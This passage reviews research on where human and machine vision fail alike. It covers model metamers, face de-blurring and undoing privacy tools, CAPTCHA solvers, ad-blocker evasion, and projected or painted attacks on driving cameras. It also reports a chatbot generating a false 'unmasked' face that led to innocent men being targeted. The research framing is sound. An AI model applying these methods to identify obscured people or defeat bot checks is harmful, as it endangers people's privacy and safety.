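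The 17 further models matter because Reznik and colleagues used them neither to make the pictures nor to choose them, so all 17 could have agreed with people on nearly every picture. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 percent and averaged 67.3 percent. The fair comparison is with the 81.3 percent agreement between two individuals, because a majority vote removes some of each person's peculiarities. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the models were about 17 points above chance and people about 31.

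Even the 67.3 percent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary photographs. The pictures come from places where some robust models disagree, and the 17 models had broadly similar training, so these pictures may be unusually hard for them. But people judged the same pictures and agreed with each other much more often.

The 17 models also agreed with one another only 67.2 percent of the time. Much of their disagreement with people therefore seems specific to particular models, so a picture that people and one model see differently won't necessarily produce the same disagreement with another model. The original four models' higher scores on pictures made with other models fit this explanation.

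Among the 17 models, the more robust ones weren't noticeably closer to people, although with so few models a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Reznik and colleagues suggest the reason is that adversarial training specifies what a model should do close to its training photographs, and the generated pictures lie outside that region.

### Pictures that only one machine can name

Attacks usually limit how much an image can change. Borji's search instead sets a minimum size for the change and requires the network's answer to stay correct. He used it to turn small photographs into the coloured noise that a network still labelled correctly.

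At the largest change, that network scored 100 percent and a second network, trained independently on CIFAR-10, scored 48.5 percent. Borji used the second network as a stand-in for people, but it seems to have overestimated how well they would do. In the pilot, five people named the object in only about 8 percent of trials at that size and chose "cannot tell" in 83 percent. Those percentages come from just 12 judgements, so they are very uncertain.

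Networks sometimes recognise objects that people can't, as with the photographs covered in stickers, but Borji's result is weaker evidence of this because the search was given the right label and used the first network's own weights to preserve it. If the pictures that people see as noise still contained good evidence of a dog, other networks should recognise the dog too. They did so about half the time on CIFAR-10, but at ImageNet scale a second network kept the label for only 10 percent of the pictures at a large change and for none at the largest.

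The search produced a clear gap between people and the machine only for photographs. The second network still classified 94 percent of the handwritten digits correctly after the largest change, so people could probably still read them too.

Adversarial training made no difference. A network that was 45 percent accurate under ordinary small attacks also kept its answer on all the heavily altered pictures. That isn't very surprising, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer.

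### Whether robust training makes equivalent pictures recognisable

Borji required only that the answer stay the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter condition in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted an image of noise until it produced nearly the same values at a chosen stage of a network as a real photograph did. The values at all later stages, including the answer, then nearly match too. They call the result a model metamer, after the colour scientists' term for different mixtures of light that look identical to people.

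If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in its metamers. Participants chose from 16 categories and did well on metamers matched at early stages. For all ten standard networks, though, their accuracy fell to near chance at the last stages, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these late-stage metamers as reliably as the original photographs.

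Human labels aren't the cause, since networks that had learned their features without labels produced equally unrecognisable pictures at late stages. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't make the pictures more recognisable either. Other networks also failed to recognise many of the pictures, and their failures closely predicted people's, which again suggests that each network ignores different things.

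People recognised the metamers of every adversarially trained vision network better than those of a standard one. Training on random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes did not have this benefit. But for every network, people still found metamers from its late stages harder to recognise than real photographs.

More robust networks didn't reliably produce metamers that people recognised better. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and human recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, and people recognised the metamers of one much better. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but robustness itself doesn't seem to be the reason.

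In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched further from the original picture. Their method makes a picture as different as possible at one stage of a network while roughly preserving the response of the unit for its category, such as "cup". Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle stage changed texture, and maximising it at a late stage changed things like the viewpoint.

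Twenty-five people then chose among 12 categories, and they recognised pictures from a robust ResNet-50 more often than those from a standard one. The advantage was greatest for changes in pixels and shrank for the more abstract changes at later stages, as the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. This may depend on how the training measures a change. The robust network was trained to resist changes limited by Euclidean distance. Pictures from a network trained with a limit on how much any one pixel could change stayed recognisable at late stages, but Tausani and colleagues tested these pictures only on other networks, not on people.

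Making a picture equivalent for several networks at once should remove some of the peculiarities that come from any single network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that pictures made this way with groups of convolutional networks are more recognisable. But groups of robust transformers can produce pictures that look natural and are still hard to recognise.

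Training a network on the parts of images that people use may bring it closer to human vision than robustness alone does. In *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), participants had marked the parts of photographs that matter for recognition, such as a monkey's face. Across 283 networks, the more accurate ones needed larger changes to fool them, but those changes matched the marked parts less well. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the marked parts, attacks on them matched those parts better than attacks on any other network in the study, including the adversarially trained ones. This shows that the trained networks and people rely on more similar parts of an image, but not that they make the same mistakes.

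A change that stops people from recognising a picture can leave a machine's answer unchanged, even if the machine is robust. This counts against inferring that a machine will fail because people do, but it doesn't mean the machine's answer is right.

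## Cases from systems in use

Some everyday technologies depend on a guess about where human and machine failures overlap. People who blur a face in a photograph assume that software won't recognise it if viewers can't. Website tests that ask visitors to click on the traffic lights depend on software failing at a task people can do. Ad blockers that analyse how a page looks, and cars that steer by camera, rely on software recognising what people recognise. One counterexample in use refutes a guess that machines always or never manage something, but it doesn't show how often the guess is wrong or why.

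### Blurred and pixelated faces

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) tested whether blurring and similar methods hide faces from neural networks. They trained the networks on obscured pictures with correct labels, assuming that an attacker has other, clear photographs of everyone who might be in the picture. Choosing among 40 people, a network correctly identified 57.75 percent of faces blurred with YouTube's tool, compared with 2.5 percent expected from guessing. With 530 celebrities, pixelating the pictures to a grid of 14 by 14 squares reduced accuracy from 75 to 58 percent, compared with 0.19 percent expected from guessing.

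There is little evidence that people would have failed on these pictures. McPherson and colleagues say only that they themselves couldn't identify the YouTube faces, and they cite earlier research in which people recognised some celebrities despite the obfuscation. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested 100 untrained people and a face-recognition network, ArcFace, on the same 320 pairs of police photographs. Each pair had one sharp photograph and one reduced in resolution, and the task was to judge whether both showed the same man.

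| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% |

At ten pixels, people did no better than chance, while the machine was nearly always right. People also didn't notice how badly they were doing. On a scale where 100 means a firm "yes" or "no" every time, their certainty fell only from 79 at 30 pixels to 77 at 10 pixels.

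At five pixels, both people and ArcFace failed, but the study compares only their overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they failed on the same pairs. The human score is probably below 50 percent because people could answer "unsure", which didn't count as correct. ArcFace had no such option. Its score may be so low partly because Merino and colleagues had picked pairs that were difficult for ArcFace at full resolution.

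Even when both people and a machine fail to recognize a face, that doesn't prove the image has lost the information needed to identify it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, blurred 97 portraits so heavily that an ordinary face-recognition system identified none of them among about 6,000 people. A network retrained on blurred faces identified 51.5 percent, and a system that generated sharp versions of the faces before looking for a match identified 95.9 percent. All three were tested on the same pictures, so the ordinary system failed because of its own limits. However, the 95.9 percent result depends on having other photographs of the same person. Without them, the system can generate a face that resembles the original but can't identify the person.

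#### What the obscured picture still contains

Blur and pixelation look similar but remove different amounts of information. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This leaves as many numbers as before, so someone who knows the weights can in principle recover the original pixels. Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with a single average. Two pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same average as two pixels of 0.5, so no one can work out the original pair from the average alone.

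Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, express this with a measure D of how different two sets of pictures are. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of photographs of two people, and M(P₁) and M(P₂) the distributions after obscuring. Then

D(M(P₁), M(P₂)) ≤ D(P₁, P₂)

for pixelation, while for a blur computed with perfect precision the two sides are equal. Real blurring software rounds its numbers, but Mahloujifar and colleagues could still approximately reverse it. They tested this on digits and licence plates, because identifying real people would have been unethical. Undoing a mild blur raised the share of licence-plate characters that a program read correctly from 35 to 88 percent. On plates pixelated to a 4 by 4 grid, the same attack left the score at 24.6 percent, close to the 22 percent the program scored when the whole plate was a single colour.

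A pixelated image can still be identifiable when there are few possibilities for what it shows. A classifier trained on house-number digits pixelated to 4 by 4 got 55 percent right, but only 24 percent at 2 by 2, not far above its score on a single block of colour. The faces that McPherson and colleagues' network recognised had far more squares than these digits. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) found in *Fantômas* that 11 of 15 ways of anonymising faces were at least partly reversible.

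A program can only invent the part of a face that a mask covers. In January 2026, social-media users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the immigration agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and a clear but artificial face spread online. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), a name of unclear origin spread with it, and at least two unconnected men with that name became targets of public anger. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* notes that the generated face did not match the agent whom reporters later identified. People looking at the mask could tell that they didn't know who was behind it, but the machine's failure was harder to spot because its output looked like a photograph.

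Some organisations have already stopped relying on blur. anlen and Ivens (2026), in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, report that Human Rights Watch changed its practice in 2024 and now tries not to film identifiable features of people who need anonymity. The experts they consulted most often recommended covering the face with a solid block of colour, and Zhai and colleagues recommend the same. So the assumption behind obscuring a face is sound if nothing of the face remains, but unsafe for ordinary blurring. None of these experiments measures how many blurred photographs already online could be identified, which also depends on who has other pictures of the people in them.

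#### Tools that try to separate human and machine vision

Newer privacy tools are designed so that either people or machines fail to recognise a face, but not both. Some scramble a face so that a server can verify a customer without anyone seeing what the customer looks like. Others alter a photograph so that friends recognise the person but a face-search engine doesn't. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to undo both kinds of protection. They generated new portraits from scrambled faces, and two commercial face-matching services accepted these as the original person in 75 to 99.6 percent of cases, depending on the tool and the service. For photographs altered to defeat face search, the top match was the right person 48 to 90 percent of the time.

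Their explanation is that people and machines rely on largely the same information in a face, so a picture useful to one contains enough to train the other. Classifiers do use faint patterns that people ignore, but a network that ordinarily depends on such patterns can still learn to use the features people use if its training rewards this. For the second kind of tool, this supports the converse claim that if friends can still recognise the face, someone can probably train a machine to recognise it too.

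### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are tests that websites use to admit people and stop programs. The most common, Google's reCAPTCHA, may show nine small photographs and ask the visitor to select those with a fire hydrant. The test works only if people are much better at this than programs, but people's answers can help programs improve. Someone who correctly selects three of the nine photographs has labelled those three "fire hydrant" and the other six "not fire hydrant". Anyone who collects enough of these labelled photographs can use them to train a program to solve the puzzles.

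*Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) describes an earlier solver of this kind by Plesner and colleagues, who trained a classifier on about 14,000 labelled images in 13 categories and reported that it solved nearly every puzzle. The argument from human labels implies that the machine should do well here, because people's answers are mostly right.

Current solvers don't need those labels. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models that run on an ordinary laptop and weren't trained on the puzzles. The models solved 58 percent of the puzzles made of separate photographs and 43.5 percent of those that cut one photograph into squares. The complete program still passed 92.6 percent of 500 live sessions, using fresh browsers with no account or history that might have made Google more trusting.

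The likely reason for the difference is that a visitor who gets one puzzle wrong usually receives another. If a program solves each puzzle with probability 0.58, independently of the others, the chance that it solves at least one of three is

1 − (1 − 0.58)³ = 1 − 0.074 ≈ 0.926.

The exact match with the reported rate is a coincidence, since real sessions mix both types of puzzle and some require several correct answers. But the calculation shows how a mediocre solver can pass a test that allows mistakes.

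The test has to allow some mistakes because people make them too. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that people solved 86.4 percent of reCAPTCHA puzzles and 89.5 percent of new puzzles about the arrangement of objects in space. People therefore seem to be better than programs at a single puzzle, though Sivakorn and Gottlieb used different puzzles. The gap is too narrow for a website to block programs without also blocking many people.

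Other designs require more than recognition. *MCA-Bench* (2025) found that vision-language models trained for the task passed over 96 percent of simple visual tests but under 2.5 percent of those that required physical interaction or several steps of reasoning. These results date from mid-2025, and they also reflect abilities other than vision, since a program might recognise every object and still fail to drag a puzzle piece convincingly.

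A website could instead build a test on an illusion and admit visitors who make the human error. This would work only if machines did not make the same error, and the experiments with illusions give little reason to expect that. Someone could train a network on people's judgements, as Kubota and colleagues did, and vision-language models often give the human answer already when asked how a classical figure *looks*. A test that asked for the true length of the lines would reject people who trusted their eyes and admit any program that measured the pixels.

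#### Altering the pictures against the solver

A website can also use adversarial examples against programs that solve its CAPTCHAs. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, simulated this with a solver that combines a fast classifier and a slower vision-language model. They altered the puzzle images by at most 4/255 per pixel to defeat the classifier, and its accuracy fell from 83 percent to zero. The alterations hardly transferred to the vision-language model, which was still 75 percent accurate on the altered images.

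Its answers then became the labels for retraining the classifier, which recovered to 65 percent. Retraining on correct labels would have brought it to 71 percent, so having a person check every picture would have added only six points. In a simulated year, the website made new perturbations every month, and the solver recovered each time. The same process taught the classifier new categories, usually after one or two puzzles.

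The classifier could therefore be fooled, as claimed, but fooling it didn't keep the solver out for long. A website that knew which second model the solver used could set a harder test by trying to fool both models at once. The assumption that people succeed and machines fail no longer holds for puzzles that ask visitors to pick out everyday objects.

### Ad blockers that look at the page

A website can hide an advertisement from a blocking program by rewriting code that visitors never see, but people must still be able to recognise the advertisement for it to serve its purpose. A blocker could therefore examine the page as it appears on the screen, assuming that a machine can recognise the advertisements that people can.

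*AdVersarial* (2018) accepts the first part of this reasoning and concludes that, to escape the contest over hidden code, such a blocker must classify what the page looks like. The study then attacks seven ad detectors with altered versions of advertisements, of the small logos that disclose advertising, and of ordinary content. The attacks misled the detectors 100 percent of the time.

Some of the attacks make the detector report an advertisement where there is none. In one, a user uploads an altered picture to Facebook, which causes the blocker to remove a different user's post. People could easily tell the post from an advertisement, so this case belongs in the row where only the machine is wrong.

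*AdVersarial* predicts that the resulting arms race will probably favour advertisers. One reason to agree is that an ad blocker runs on its users' computers, so an advertiser can get a copy and test each advertisement against it before publishing. The CAPTCHA solver that recovered from attacks suggests a possible defence, which is to have a second, different model relabel whatever fooled the first. But the blocker has to decide while the page loads, and users will already have seen an advertisement that evades it for a day.

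Because people can recognise ordinary advertisements, there is reason to hope that someone can build a machine that does too. But the machine may still fail once an advertiser searches for pictures that fool it, as the detectors in this study did.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that hides a road sign in a printed advertisement, so that a passing car's driver-assistance system reads the sign and reacts to it.

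### Painted and projected roads

People can drive mainly by sight, and supporters of driving with cameras alone argue from this ability that a machine with cameras should be able to do so too. But a picture of a road can look like a real road, and some scenes with such pictures might also deceive a human driver.

Researchers have fooled a driver-assistance system with light alone. In *MobilBye* (2019), a projector carried by a drone displayed a speed-limit sign beside a city street, and a commercial camera system in a passing Renault reported a limit of 90 km/h where the real limit was 30. A person might also take a projected sign for a real one. But the system responded differently from a person when the researchers projected 21 unusual limits. It ignored 15 of them, including 27 and 43, read 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, and reported both 180 and 190 as 110. A person would read 71 correctly and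 find it suspicious as a speed limit.

A 2020 study by Nassi and colleagues extended the idea to projected pedestrians as well as signs. According to the summary in *Ghost Attack* (2026), the cars' vision systems took the flat images for solid obstacles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane markings in front of a small test vehicle's camera and contrasts them with imperceptible perturbations. The false markings also look authentic to people, and the system works as designed when it detects them. Following them is a shared error only if a human driver would follow them too, and a driver may see a marking clearly without believing it.

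Drawings can also exploit perspective, like pavement art that looks solid from one viewpoint. In the simulated streets of *PHANTOM* (2025), such drawings fooled object detectors in every daytime trial at 7 to 8 metres, and in 50 to 100 percent of evening and night trials at 4 to 7 metres. Because the trials were simulated, these percentages are not estimates of how often a real car would be fooled.

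#### The painted wall

The best-known case is a test that Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes videos, published in March 2025. He put up a wall painted to look like the road ahead, as in the Road Runner cartoons. A Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, hit the wall at 40 mph, according to 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025). A Lexus fitted with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, stopped in time.

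Lidar finds the distance d from the time t that a pulse takes to return:

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A wall 30 metres away returns the pulse after 0.2 millionths of a second whatever someone has painted on it, while an open road does not. The paint can therefore mislead a person and a camera without affecting this measurement. Lidar plays the part of the ruler in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

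A camera-only system won't necessarily hit the wall. A painting can match the view from one place, but as a car approaches, the near and far parts of a real road move differently across the image, while a flat wall expands as a single surface. The wall's edges may also show. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails* (2025) describes a Tesla owner's repeat of the test, in which a car with the newer version of the company's driving software stopped and one with the older version didn't. Both versions rely on cameras. The site, which is for Tesla enthusiasts, also disputes whether Rober used the driver-assistance feature properly.

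These tests show that a camera-based system can fail to recognise a wall, though one did recognise it in the owner's test. They don't show what caused the first crash, because the Tesla and the Lexus differed in their software as well as their sensors and, if the critics are right, in how the driver used them.

The car tests also don't give a failure rate. If a car crashes in the only run of a test, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is 2.5 to 100 percent. The 500 CAPTCHA sessions, by comparison, give that program's success rate to within about two percentage points under the conditions tested. Comparing two cars also can't show whether the wall would have fooled a person. Testing that would require human drivers to approach the wall at the same speed without being told it was there.
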